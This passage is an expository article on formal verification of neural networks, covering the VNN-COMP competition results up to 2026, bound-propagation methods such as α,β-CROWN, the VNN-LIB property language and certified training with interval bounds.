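Suppose someone wants to replace the example network with the formula w = 2x1, which needs no ReLUs. The two networks agree exactly when x1 is between 0.5 and 1 and x2 is between −0.5 and 0.5, because both ReLUs are active there. They are not equivalent on the full range of inputs, since at (0, 1) the original gives 1 and the replacement gives 0.

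The postconditions in this formula can hide differences. Suppose the postcondition requires outputs of at least 0. At (−1, 0), the original gives 0 and the replacement gives −2. Since −2 fails the postcondition, the "if" part is false, and the formula does not count this input as a difference. A user who wants ordinary equivalence should leave the postcondition empty.

### The table of 2018

The survey's table has a row for each type of network and a column for each kind of property. Here are the numbers of papers in each cell:

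| Type of network | Local invariance | Global invariance | Invertibility | Equivalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binarised | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Deep, with ReLUs only | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Deep, with ReLUs and pooling | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Deep, with no restriction on the units | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mostly shallow, with any activation function | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The table has 20 entries because three papers appear twice. Seventeen entries concern invariance, two concern invertibility and one concerns equivalence.

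Although binarised networks were a small specialty, they fill the only complete row, probably because they translate exactly into Boolean logic, which let researchers apply existing solvers to new kinds of questions. Korneev and colleagues (2018), for instance, used solvers for the inverse task of generating images that meet given constraints.

The row for unrestricted deep networks contains only the work of Huang and colleagues, which Leofante and colleagues considered a prototype, in contrast to the many mature programs for training such networks. They also called invertibility and equivalence mostly unexplored, and suggested that proving an output impossible could help people debug a network before using it. As the example of y = 2.5 shows, that proof is an invariance proof, so existing tools could already produce it, at least for small networks.

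### What has filled the gaps

Verifiers now cover many more types of network. According to its developers, α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, supports convolutional and recurrent networks, curved activation functions and transformers, the architecture behind modern language models. One benchmark tests verifiers on local robustness proofs for two small image transformers with about 70,000 parameters each. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the 200 properties, while ACT, a verifier from the University of New South Wales, reported that all 200 hold. These totals need some caution because the benchmark's designers removed the images for which they could find a counterexample, so the benchmark would rarely expose a verifier that wrongly reports "holds".

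Verifiers can also handle larger networks. In 2018 Leofante and colleagues wrote that networks with millions of parameters create "prohibitively large search spaces". In 2026 α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties in a benchmark on VGGNet-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. These properties are local, and some allow changes to only a few pixels. Global proofs mostly concern networks with few inputs. For example, one benchmark requires safety conditions to hold for every state of a controlled system, but each system has only two to six state variables.

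Progress on binarised networks is less clear. The 2026 competition has one benchmark for them, with 45 robustness problems on traffic-sign classifiers. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36, but no tool proved any of the properties.

Some new benchmarks don't fit the 2018 table because their designers put part of the property into the network. In one, a network that uses only ReLUs predicts how to run an electrical grid. The benchmark's designers wanted to check whether the predictions obey physical limits, which involve sines and cosines. The competition's language for properties could not express those functions, so the designers added the calculation to the network as extra layers. The network's row in the table therefore changed because of the property being checked.

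### Properties that relate several networks or inputs

The 2018 table also has no column for properties that compare two inputs to the same network. One such property is monotonicity, which requires that the output not decrease when an input increases. Several competition benchmarks require this, including one on networks that estimate the remaining life of aircraft parts. Another is individual fairness, which *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models* (Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues, 2025) defines as the requirement that similar people receive similar results. Pulina and Tacchella studied a related property, sensitivity, in 2012, and the survey counted it as a form of invariance.

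This has some justification, because a verifier can treat such comparisons as invariance properties of a larger network. To compare the example network with its replacement, one can merge them into one network with the single output d = y − w. The two are equivalent within a tolerance of 0.1 if d always stays between −0.1 and 0.1. To check monotonicity, one merges two copies of one network, feeds the second copy the larger input and requires its output to be at least as large as the first copy's.

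Merging was the standard workaround for years because the first version of VNN-LIB, the field's property language, assumed a single network with one input and one output. Roy and colleagues object that a solver given only the merged network cannot share the bounds it has computed for one copy with the other, and that the merged file is not the one the user will run.

Version 2.0 lets a query name several networks and state how they are related. The declaration "equal-to" introduces another copy of the same network, while "isomorphic-to" introduces an isomorphic network, normally one with the same structure but possibly different weights.

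The 2026 competition included two sets of 50 problems that required the new version: "isomorphic ACAS Xu" and "monotonic ACAS Xu". Each problem had a time limit of about 100 seconds. The results include Vibecheck and CORA, which placed second and sixth in the competition's main track:

| Verifier | Isomorphic: holds | Isomorphic: violated | Isomorphic: undecided | Monotonic: violated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
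| α,β-CROWN | 46 | 4 | 0 | 50 |
| PyRAT | 40 | 0 | 10 | 50 |
| Vibecheck | 34 | 4 | 12 | 50 |
| CORA | 28 | 4 | 18 | 47 |
| NNV | – | – | – | 50 |

Ladner and colleagues published these results before they had received descriptions of the two sets, so only the names indicate what the properties are. If the isomorphic set compares the outputs of two networks, it fills the cell for equivalence of ReLU networks, which was empty in 2018. The 46 proofs would then be good evidence that verifiers can handle such comparisons, but only for networks with 300 ReLUs each. The monotonic set is much weaker evidence because all 50 of its properties are false, so it tests only how well a tool finds counterexamples.

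None of the benchmarks described in the competition's report is dedicated to invertibility. A VNN-LIB query is a check for whether any values meet certain conditions. It can be used to find an input that produces a given output, but it can't express the claim that every output in a set has such an input. Some verifiers do more than the 2018 task of finding one input. If a property is false, NNV can compute the complete set of inputs that violate it, and CORA computes a set that encloses all the unsafe inputs.

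### Complete and incomplete verifiers

Later classifications focus more on the verifiers than on the properties. Dolcetti and colleagues classify SMT and mixed-integer programming as complete verification methods. In their classification, the incomplete methods are linear programming, its generalisation semidefinite programming, and abstract interpretation, which computes a set that contains every possible output. Incomplete methods scale better and never miss a violation, but they can raise false alarms.

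Incomplete and complete methods are closely related. For the example network, linear programming alone was incomplete and could not decide whether y ≤ 2.5. Letting the solver split on the phases of the ReLUs made the method complete and decided the question.

SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal tool, searches for counterexamples and then computes bounds without splitting. α,β-CROWN uses the same library for its bounds but also splits. On 1,080 problems about sentence classifiers in the 2026 competition, both tools found all 662 violations. SuperSimple proved 161 of the remaining 418 properties and α,β-CROWN proved all of them, so most of the proofs needed splitting or one of α,β-CROWN's other refinements.

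A complete verifier is guaranteed to return an answer only if it has unlimited time. König (2025), in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, tested eight complete verifiers on 79 image classifiers, using about one year of GPU time and 16 years of CPU time. One category contained 2,500 robustness problems on ReLU networks that classify handwritten digits. Of these, 1,913 were solved by at least one of the five CPU-based verifiers, but only 42 were solved by all five. Of the same number of problems with small colour photographs, none were solved by all five. König concludes that the best verifiers complement each other, and that a competition ranking does not show this.

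Completeness also depends on the network. A ReLU can be split into two linear cases, so the number of cases is finite, but splitting an S-shaped activation function produces two shorter curves that the verifier still has to approximate. König lists α,β-CROWN as complete and notes that it accepts S-shaped functions, but the tool is not guaranteed to settle every question about networks that use them.

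### Deterministic and probabilistic guarantees

The usual kind of sound verifier gives a deterministic guarantee, meaning that no counterexample exists if it reports "holds". Other methods guarantee only that a violation is unlikely, which often allows them to handle larger networks. NNV has a mode of this second kind, based on a statistical technique called conformal prediction.

We can illustrate the basic idea with the example network. If we run it on 99 random inputs and record the largest output, a new input drawn the same way has at most a 1% chance of exceeding that maximum, because each of the 100 inputs is equally likely to have the largest output. This argument doesn't depend on the network's weights or ReLUs, so it works equally well for a huge network.

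However, the guarantee applies only to inputs drawn at random in the same way, and an attacker doesn't choose inputs at random. Adversarial examples may occupy such a small part of the input space that random samples almost never hit them, so a 99% guarantee can hold even when they exist. Probabilistic guarantees are therefore better suited to random disturbances, such as sensor noise, than to deliberate attacks.

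SobolBox, another entrant in 2026, samples inputs evenly, then searches near the most extreme outputs for more extreme ones, which gives neither kind of guarantee. If every output it finds satisfies the property, it can report that the property holds. Its developer calls these verdicts "high-confidence but unsound", because the search may have missed a worse output. The competition has no separate category for such answers. On a benchmark of 32 problems about networks with two inputs, SobolBox reported 20 properties as true and 12 as violated, and earned the same full marks as tools that had proved their results.

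### Reachability, optimisation and search

In their 2019 survey, Liu and colleagues classified methods by technique. Reachability methods compute a set that contains all the outputs a network can produce. Optimisation methods treat the network as a system of constraints and look for the worst possible output. Search methods divide the problem into cases and look for a counterexample in each.

Many verifiers combine these techniques. The following table shows where five of them fall in each of the three classifications. Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, did not enter the 2026 competition.

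| Verifier | Complete? | Guarantee | Main techniques |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | Yes for ReLU networks, with splitting | Deterministic | Reachability, optimisation and search |
| PyRAT | Not in a single pass, but splitting settles more cases | Deterministic | Reachability and search |
| NNV | Only in its exact mode | Deterministic or probabilistic | Reachability, after a search by sampling |
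| NeuralSAT | Yes for ReLU networks | Deterministic | Search, reachability and optimisation |
| Marabou | Yes for ReLU networks | Deterministic | Search and optimisation |

A tool's technique helps explain which problems it suits. PyRAT encloses the values of each layer in zonotopes, which are simple, symmetric shapes. On small problems it splits the input region into smaller pieces, which works well with few inputs, as in ACAS Xu. An image has thousands of inputs, so halving each input's range would produce far too many pieces. For larger ReLU networks, PyRAT splits on the phases of the ReLUs instead.

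NeuralSAT is harder to classify. Its outer loop, taken from Boolean solvers, guesses the phases of ReLUs and learns from contradictions. But to find the contradictions, it approximates the network's possible values, as a reachability method does, and solves linear programs with Gurobi. α,β-CROWN bounds the values layer by layer, adjusts the bounds to be as tight as possible, and splits the remaining cases. It uses all three techniques, so classifying it by technique does little to distinguish it from its competitors.

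The classifications are more useful for the separate stages of a verifier. In the 2026 competition, NNV typically worked through these stages until one of them gave an answer:

1. It runs the network on a fixed number of sample inputs to look for a violation.
2. It computes a coarse set that contains all possible outputs, which may be enough to prove the property.
3. It repeats the calculation with a tighter set.
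4. If the network is small enough, it computes the exact set of outputs, which settles the question either way.

If the program has no bugs, a "holds" verdict from the second stage is as reliable as one from the fourth. A "holds" verdict from NNV's probabilistic mode is a weaker claim. Users therefore need to know which stage or mode produced a verdict, and they can't determine this from the verifier's name alone.

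## 2018 to 2026: bound propagation, common formats and a yearly competition

Reluplex kept every constraint of the network exact and delayed case analysis as long as possible. The leading verifiers of 2026 instead begin by computing a quick, coarse bound on the output, and they split into cases only where the bound doesn't settle whether the property holds. Each step takes little enough computation that a verifier can run a very large number of them.

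### Bounds on the example network

Interval arithmetic, the method that needs the least computation, computes a lower and an upper bound on each value in the network. In the example network, z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2 both lie between −2 and 2, so each ReLU outputs something between 0 and 2, and y is at most 4. This bound is too loose to prove y ≤ 3 or y ≤ 2.5, because interval arithmetic treats z1 and z2 as unrelated. They cannot both equal 2, since x2 would have to be both 1 and −1.

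The triangle relaxation keeps more information. If a ReLU's input z lies between l and u, with l below zero and u above it, the output h lies in the triangle that these three lines enclose:

- h ≥ 0
- h ≥ z
- h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

For l = −2 and u = 2, the upper line is h ≤ (z + 2)/2. Substituting it for both ReLUs proves that y ≤ x1 + 2 ≤ 3, the same bound that the mixed-integer solver started from. The input x2 cancels because the calculation inserts the input ranges only after substituting the formulas.

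For y ≤ 2.5, the verifier splits into the same three cases as the mixed-integer solver, but a few additions now take the place of a linear program in each:

- **z1 ≤ 0:** y ≤ (z2 + 2)/2 ≤ 2
- **z1 ≥ 0 and z2 ≤ 0:** y = x1 + x2 ≤ 2
- **z1 ≥ 0 and z2 ≥ 0:** y = 2x1 ≤ 2

Splitting and bounding in this way until every case is settled is called branch and bound.

### CROWN, α and β

The CROWN algorithm of 2018 performs this substitution on networks with many layers. To find an upper limit for an output, it works backwards:

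1. Write the output as a weighted sum of the last layer's ReLU outputs.
2. Replace each ReLU output with a line in its input z: the upper line if its weight is positive, a lower line if its weight is negative.
3. Replace each z with its formula in terms of the layer before.
4. Repeat until only the network's inputs remain, then insert their ranges.

To find a lower limit, the verifier swaps the lines in step 2. To prove that a digit classifier is locally robust, it finds a lower limit for the correct label's score minus each of the nine other scores, and checks that all nine limits are positive.

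The lines depend on l and u, so the verifier needs these limits for every hidden ReLU before it can start. It can compute them by running the same procedure on the part of the network that ends at each ReLU. One backward pass takes about as long as computing a gradient in training, according to *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial from the group that develops the verifier.

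The same scheme works for any operation that fits between two linear functions. Transformers, for instance, multiply values. If x is at least a and y is at least b, then (x − a)(y − b) can't be negative, so xy ≥ bx + ay − ab. The right-hand side is linear, and similar inequalities bound the product from above. Li and colleagues list sines, exponentials and square roots among the operations that α,β-CROWN supports.

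The Greek letters in the verifier's name stand for two sets of adjustable numbers. The α's are the slopes of the lower lines. The triangle has two lower sides, h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z, but CROWN can use only one lower line per ReLU, and any line h ≥ αz with α between 0 and 1 is valid. In the example network, setting α = 1 for both ReLUs gives y ≥ z1 + z2 = 2x1, which can be as low as −2, while α = 0 gives y ≥ 0, the true minimum. On a large network, nobody knows the best slopes in advance, so α-CROWN improves them step by step with the same gradient methods used to train networks.

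The β's make use of the splits. In the case z1 ≥ 0 and z2 ≤ 0, y equals x1 + x2. If the verifier simply inserts the ranges of x1 and x2, it gets y ≥ −2, although the case itself rules out negative values. So β-CROWN subtracts a multiple of z1. Since z1 isn't negative here, the subtraction can only lower the value, and for any β ≥ 0

y ≥ (x1 + x2) − β(x1 + x2) = (1 − β)(x1 + x2)

With β = 0 the limit is −2, and with β = 1 it is 0. Mathematicians know β as a Lagrange multiplier.

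Every permitted choice of α and β gives a valid bound (apart from rounding error), though a poor choice gives a weaker one. The verifier can therefore stop optimising at any point and use the bound it has.

α,β-CROWN also uses cutting planes. A cutting plane is an extra linear constraint that every counterexample must satisfy but that some points in the relaxation don't. Suppose the verifier has shown that no counterexample exists with ReLUs A and C active and ReLU B inactive. If the variable d is 1 for an active ReLU and 0 for an inactive one, every remaining counterexample satisfies

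dA + dC − dB ≤ 1

The excluded combination would give 2, which breaks this constraint. The verifier can then apply the constraint in all the other cases, where it also excludes fractional values such as dA = dC = 0.9 and dB = 0.1. BICCOS, a 2024 extension, derives such constraints from the cases the verifier has already closed.

Graphics processors suit bound propagation well. A bounding pass consists mainly of multiplying large tables of numbers and performs the same operations for every case, so a processor can handle many cases together. Li and colleagues report bounding tens of thousands of pieces of an input region at once. Simplex, the algorithm inside Reluplex, is much harder to parallelise because each step starts from the result of the previous one.

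### Splitting the inputs instead

A verifier can also split the region of allowed inputs. The tutorial describes two rules for choosing where. One halves the longest side of the region. The other looks at the current linear bound and halves the side for which width times coefficient is largest. In the bound y ≤ x1 + 2, the coefficient of x2 is 0, so this rule picks x1:

| Range of x1 | Upper bound on y | Is y ≤ 2.5 proved? |
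|---|---|---|
| −1 to 0 | 1.33 | Yes |
| 0 to 1 | 2.67 | No, split again |
| 0 to 0.5 | 1.8 | Yes |
| 0.5 to 1 | 2.4 | Yes |

The bounds improve because smaller ranges for x1 mean smaller ranges for z1 and z2, which make the triangles thinner. Two splits are enough here, as they were with the ReLUs.

The property y ≤ 2 is also true. Splitting on the ReLUs proves it with the same three cases as before, but splitting the inputs never does. The maximum of 2 occurs at (1, 1), where z2 is exactly 0. Any box around that corner, however small, contains inputs where z2 is positive and inputs where it is negative, so the relaxation's upper bound there is always slightly above 2. Input splitting therefore needs a property that holds with some margin, as well as a network with few inputs. Control problems, the subject of the tutorial, often meet both conditions.

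### Zonotopes, star sets and learned clauses

CROWN works backwards from the output, while reachability tools such as PyRAT, CORA and NNV work forwards, passing a set of possible values from layer to layer.

A zonotope describes each value as a sum of shared error terms, each between −1 and 1. In the example, x1 and x2 can themselves serve as error terms. A ReLU adds a new one, because the standard zonotope method encloses it between two parallel lines instead of in a triangle:

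h1 = z1/2 + 1/2 + e1/2

The second ReLU has the same form, with the error term e2. Adding the two gives y = x1 + 1 + e1/2 + e2/2, which lies between −1 and 3. Again x2 cancels, so the upper limit is as good as CROWN's. The lower limit is worse because the lower line must be parallel to the upper one, which amounts to fixing α at 1/2.

A star set combines such a formula with a list of linear constraints, so it can represent all three sides of the triangle. However, the tool must solve a linear program for each limit it needs. Star sets also have an exact mode, in which the tool splits the set in two wherever a ReLU changes phase. NNV and nnenum, a verifier from Stony Brook University, both use star sets.

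| Method | Proven range of y |
|---|---|
| Intervals | 0 to 4 |
| Zonotopes | −1 to 3 |
| CROWN with the best slopes | 0 to 3 |
| Star sets with triangles | 0 to 3 |
| CROWN with α, β and the three cases | 0 to 2 |
| Exact star sets | 0 to 2 |

NeuralSAT differs from the others mainly in how it remembers closed cases. Write a for "the first ReLU is active" and b for "the second ReLU is active", and look for an input with y > 2.5:

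1. Guess "not a". Then y ≤ 2, a contradiction, so record the clause "a".
2. Guess "not b". Again y ≤ 2, so record "b".
3. Both a and b must now be true. Then y = 2x1 ≤ 2, which is another contradiction, and no guess remains to undo. The property holds.

This saves no work with two ReLUs. But suppose a search has fixed the phases of 20 ReLUs and the contradiction depends on only three of them. The clause then rules out that combination of three phases throughout the rest of the search, where ordinary branch and bound might reach the same contradiction again. The constraint on A, B and C above does the same thing with a linear inequality, so both families of tools now use this idea.

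### A common language for the problems

In 2018 Leofante and colleagues asked for common standards and benchmark collections. Both came largely through the competition, VNN-COMP. Since 2021 its organisers have required each network as an ONNX file, a format that common training software can export, and each property as a VNN-LIB file. For the example network and the limit 2.5, a file in VNN-LIB 1.0 could read:

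```
(declare-const X_0 Real)
(declare-const X_1 Real)
(declare-const Y_0 Real)
(assert (>= X_0 -1))
(assert (<= X_0 1))
(assert (>= X_1 -1))
(assert (<= X_1 1))
(assert (>= Y_0 2.5))
```

The file describes what would count as a counterexample, so the answer "unsatisfiable" means that none exists and y always stays below 2.5. The file contains no reference to the network, and only a naming convention connects X and Y to the inputs and outputs of the accompanying ONNX file.

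VNN-LIB 1.0 took its notation from SMT-LIB, the language of general SMT solvers, which made it easy to read. But it had no precise grammar or standard parser. Every team wrote its own parser, and Ladner and colleagues report that the tools ended up accepting slightly different languages. The language also couldn't express some ordinary properties. One benchmark, on a controller that steers a taxiing aircraft, involves checking whether the network's output stays close to a given linear function of its input. Version 1.0 couldn't compare an output with an input, so the benchmark's designers added connections that copy the inputs to the output layer, and another layer that computes the linear function.

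The dependence on ONNX was a deeper problem. The meaning of a VNN-LIB file depends on a second file in a format that keeps changing, whereas an SMT-LIB file contains its whole question and has a fixed meaning. Roy and colleagues address this with a "network theory", a minimal list of what any network format must define for a query to have a meaning. VNN-LIB 2.0 refers only to this list, so a new ONNX version doesn't require a new VNN-LIB. VNN-LIB 2.0 also has a formal grammar, a type system and a formal semantics, but it does not define what each ONNX operation computes, which remains a gap in ONNX.

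The move to version 2.0 was quick. All 24 benchmarks in the main track of 2026 came in both versions, and four others came only in 2.0. Parsers exist for C++, Python, Julia and OCaml. Tools still fell back on the version 1.0 files when they didn't support a construct in the new ones. The organisers want to drop version 1.0 next year.

### The competition

According to its website, VNN-COMP began with a workshop in 2019, and the first edition of the competition followed in 2020. Anyone can propose a benchmark, which is a set of related problems with a time limit for each, and the participating teams vote on the proposals. Since 2024, benchmarks with votes from at least half the teams go into the regular track, and those with fewer votes go into the extended track. The tools run on rented machines of equal cost.

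Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024), in *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*, and Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe the two editions before the latest:

| Year | Regular benchmarks | Extended benchmarks | Tools | First three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 12 | 8 | 8 | α,β-CROWN, PyRAT, Marabou |
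| 2025 | 16 | 9 | 7 | α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, PyRAT |
| 2026 | 24 | 6 | 13 | α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, PyRAT |

NeVer2 placed sixth in 2024. Its team included Tacchella, who built NeVer with Pulina in 2010. The tool still refines an abstraction step by step, now with symbolic bounds and star sets. The organisers write that 11 teams submitted tools for 2026, but they list 13 tools. Stony Brook and Vanderbilt University entered two each, which probably explains the difference.

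On each benchmark, the best tool receives 100 points and the others receive a proportional share. Of the 3,618 problems in 2026, 3,373 were in the regular track. These are the first five tools in that track:

| Verifier | Score in 2026 (of 2,400) | Problems solved | Share solved | Share without sentence classifiers | Score in 2025 (of 1,600) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | 94% | 91% | 1,566.9 |
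| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | 92% | 88% | – |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | 79% | 71% | 1,228.4 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | 78% | 73% | 1,430.2 |
| NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,991 | 59% | 48% | 796.4 |

The fifth column leaves out the 1,080 problems on sentence classifiers, most of which have counterexamples that are easy to find. NeuralSAT solved more of the remaining problems than PyRAT did. NeuralSAT would also have placed third overall if it had not lost points for wrong verdicts. The first two tools are far ahead of the rest by any of these counts. Vibecheck was new in 2026, and its team built it with an AI coding agent.

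In the extended track, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT again took the first three places, and α,β-CROWN received credit for all 245 problems. NeuralSAT entered only the regular track.

Most of the difficulty lies in proving properties rather than finding violations. In the regular track, SuperSimple, which never splits, found 1,007 violations and proved 544 properties, while α,β-CROWN found 1,182 and proved 1,982. Users who want proofs usually need a sophisticated verifier, but those who mainly want to find faults in a network may not.

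The ranking may not reflect the tools' quality in general. The α,β-CROWN team proposed seven of the 24 regular benchmarks, and members of the Vibecheck team helped propose three others. Teams may also tune their tools to known benchmarks, although the NeuralSAT team says it does not. I don't see clear signs that this decided the outcome, since Vibecheck equalled or beat α,β-CROWN on three of the seven benchmarks the α,β-CROWN team proposed. But a new kind of network could easily change the ranking.

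Improvement in the tools between 2025 and 2026 is also hard to measure. α,β-CROWN earned 98% of the possible points in both years, which shows only that it was nearly always the best tool in the competition. It solved 2,575 regular problems in 2025 and 3,164 in 2026, but the set of problems had also changed. In both years, the organisers listed benchmarks for tracking year-to-year progress among their ideas for future editions.

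ACAS Xu results can be compared over a longer period because the networks and properties have stayed the same since 2017. The competition checks four of the properties on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, for a total of 186 problems. The original runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The competition now limits each problem to 116 seconds so that the whole set fits into six hours. α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT solved all 186.

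The first 45 problems in the published timings appear to concern the property about a distant, much slower intruder. Reluplex had taken 110 hours to check this property on 41 of the networks, while PyRAT took less than three seconds for each of the 45 problems. Faster hardware accounts for part of the speedup, but graphics processors are not essential, since nnenum ran on ordinary processors and also proved all 139 of the ACAS Xu properties that hold.

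### Why parameter counts mislead

People often measure progress by the size of the largest verified network, which has grown from 300 ReLUs in 2017 to the 138 million parameters of VGGNet-16. α,β-CROWN handled that network, as did PyRAT and NeuralSAT, which each proved 15 of its 18 properties.

The number of parameters mostly determines how long one bounding pass takes. The number of passes depends on how many ReLUs can change phase within the allowed set of inputs, and a small set leaves most of them fixed. If each input of the example network may move by up to 0.1 from (0.5, −1) within its range, z1 stays below −0.3 and z2 stays above 1.3, so neither ReLU can switch. The network is then linear on this set, and a single pass gives the exact answer, as it would for a network with millions of ReLUs if none of them could switch.

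VGGNet-16 takes 150,528 input values. Some of the benchmark's 18 properties allow all of them to change, while others allow changes to only a single pixel. A proof of such a property covers a tiny part of the network's possible inputs. Another benchmark tests object classifiers with up to 7.4 million parameters against camera movements on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre. Three tools solved 99 of its 100 problems. A third benchmark includes networks with only two inputs but up to 67 million parameters, most of which are zero.

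A benchmark at the other extreme concerns a controller for a small drone, whose network has 275 parameters and six inputs. The properties require a function of the drone's state, comparable to its energy, to fall at every step so that the drone settles into a stable position. This must hold throughout large ring-shaped regions of possible states. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved all 68 true properties. NNV and PyRAT proved none, although PyRAT had handled most of the VGGNet-16 benchmark.

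Another benchmark, Relusplitter, is designed to separate size from difficulty. It uses a program that adds ReLUs that can switch to a network without changing the function the network computes. Whether the property holds does not change, but the verifier has more work to do. On this set, which mixes original and rewritten networks, PyRAT solved 78% of the problems and Bright, a verifier from the University of Kent, solved 68%. A claim that a verifier "scales to" some number of parameters is therefore hard to interpret without the set of inputs.

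## 2018 to 2026: training networks so that they can be verified

How hard a network is to verify depends partly on its weights, so researchers began training networks to be easier to verify. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) describes an early method by Xiao and colleagues, who trained networks to have fewer ReLUs that could switch phase near the training examples, so that a mixed-integer solver had fewer cases to split. Certified training goes further by including a verifier's bound in the training loss.

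### The worst-case objective

Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers. For local robustness, what matters is the largest loss that any allowed change to the input can cause. Training should therefore find weights that minimise the average, over all training examples (x0, label), of

max { loss(ν(x), label) : x within ε of x0 }

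Computing this maximum exactly is as hard as verification, and training would have to do it many times for every example, so in practice training uses an estimate.

Adversarial training estimates the maximum loss from below. It runs an attack, usually projected gradient descent (PGD), which moves the input step by step in the direction that increases the loss, and then trains the network on the worst input it finds. The attack can miss a worse input, as Gowal and colleagues show. They ran PGD on an image of an eight for 200 steps from each of ten random starting points, and the network gave the right label every time. An exhaustive search then found an allowed change that made the network classify the image as a two.

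Certified training estimates the maximum from above. An incomplete verifier computes a value that the loss cannot exceed anywhere in the region, so

adversarial loss ≤ worst-case loss ≤ verified loss

Reducing the verified loss also limits the worst-case loss, while reducing the adversarial loss may only produce a network that resists the particular attack used in training.

### One training step with interval bounds

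Suppose each input to the example network can move by up to 0.25 from (0.5, 0), and training should keep the output y low in this region, so the loss is y. Both ReLUs are active throughout the region, so y equals 2x1 and the worst-case loss is 1.5. An attack that stops at (0.7, 0.1) gives a loss of 1.4.

Interval bound propagation (IBP) computes the centre and the radius of each layer's range:

- centre of z = W · (centre of x) + b
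- radius of z = |W| · (radius of x)

Here |W| is the matrix of the weights' absolute values. Both z1 and z2 have centre 0.5 and radius 0.5, so they lie between 0 and 1. The ReLUs leave these limits unchanged, and the upper limit on y, which is the verified loss, is 2.

The step then changes the weights. To keep the arithmetic short, only one number, a, changes here, with z1 = x1 + a·x2 and z2 = x1 − a·x2. The verified loss is 1.5 + 0.5a, so its slope is 0.5, and gradient descent with a step size of 0.4 lowers a from 1 to 0.8. The verified loss falls from 2 to 1.9.

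The true worst case is still 1.5, so the step made the network easier to bound but no safer in this region. Gowal and colleagues observed the same effect in real networks. Interval bounds are often very loose on an ordinary network, but training can adapt the network until the bounds are tight.

Lowering a from 1 to 0.8 also lowers the network's output at the input (0, 1), which equals a. If the correct output there is 1 in the training data, training on the ordinary loss will raise a again. Certified training has to balance fitting the data against making the network verifiable, and the resulting networks usually do much worse on unaltered inputs than ordinary ones.

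For a classifier, Gowal and colleagues assemble a pessimistic set of scores, with the lowest possible score for the correct label and the highest possible score for every other label. They compute the usual classification loss on these scores and combine it with the loss on the unaltered input:

total loss = κ · ordinary loss + (1 − κ) · verified loss

Training starts as ordinary training, with κ = 1 and ε = 0. Then κ gradually falls to 1/2 while ε rises to its target, because training with the full verified loss from the start is unstable. The bounds take about as much computation as running the network twice. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, this method raised the share of test images with a robustness proof from 21.8% to 32.0%. These proofs cover changes of up to 8/255 of the full range in each colour value.

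### Why looser bounds can train better

Tighter bounds prove more about a finished network, so they should also be better for training. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021), in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, found the opposite. They trained the same digit classifier with several bounding methods and measured the share of test images with a proof for ε = 0.3. The tightness score in the table measures how much each method can prove about an ordinarily trained network:

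| Bounds used in training | Tightness | Images with a proof |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals (IBP) | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| Hybrid of intervals and symbolic bounds (hBox) | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| Intervals, with CROWN for the last layer | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| Zonotopes | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% |

The problem lies in the search for good weights. If one method is strictly tighter than another, it can prove everything the looser method can prove about any network, so the best network for the tighter method is at least as good as the best network for the looser one. Jovanović and colleagues state this as a theorem. hBox is strictly tighter than intervals, yet training with hBox gave a worse result, so gradient descent evidently failed to find a better network that existed.

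One of their two explanations is that some bounds can jump when a weight changes slightly. For a ReLU with input z and output h, the original form of CROWN uses the lower line h ≥ 0 if the range of z extends at least as far below zero as above it, and h ≥ z otherwise. If z ranges from −1 to 0.99, the lower limit on h is 0. If a tiny change to a weight extends the range to 1.01, the lower line switches and the limit drops to −1. The gradient just before the jump does not reflect it. Interval bounds have no such jumps.

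The other explanation is sensitivity. The loss computed with zonotopes, for example, changes smoothly but depends on the weights in a complicated way, so the gradient poorly predicts the effect of even a modest step. Jovanović and colleagues tried to modify the tighter methods and found that improving one of these properties often made another worse. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) instead smooths the loss so that training can benefit from the tighter bounds.

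Jovanović and colleagues cite a 2020 proof by Baader and colleagues that networks with interval certificates can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired. But the proof doesn't guarantee that training will find such a network, or that the network will be small enough to use.

### Mixing the two losses

The most successful recent methods combine attacks with interval bounds. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, compare two of them with older methods. SABR uses an attack to find a bad input and then computes interval bounds only for a small box around it. MTL-IBP takes a weighted average:

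α · verified loss + (1 − α) · adversarial loss

In the example above, the verified loss was 2, the adversarial loss was 1.4, and the true worst case was 1.5. With α = 0.5, the mixture is 1.7, which is closer to the worst case than the verified loss and still above it. With α = 0.1, the mixture is 1.46, which is closer still but below the worst case, so it is not a valid bound. SABR's loss can also fall below the worst case, because the worst input may lie outside its small box.

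These methods therefore give up soundness during training, which is harmless as long as nobody treats the training loss as a guarantee. After training, a complete verifier checks the network on each test image, and only this check produces proofs.

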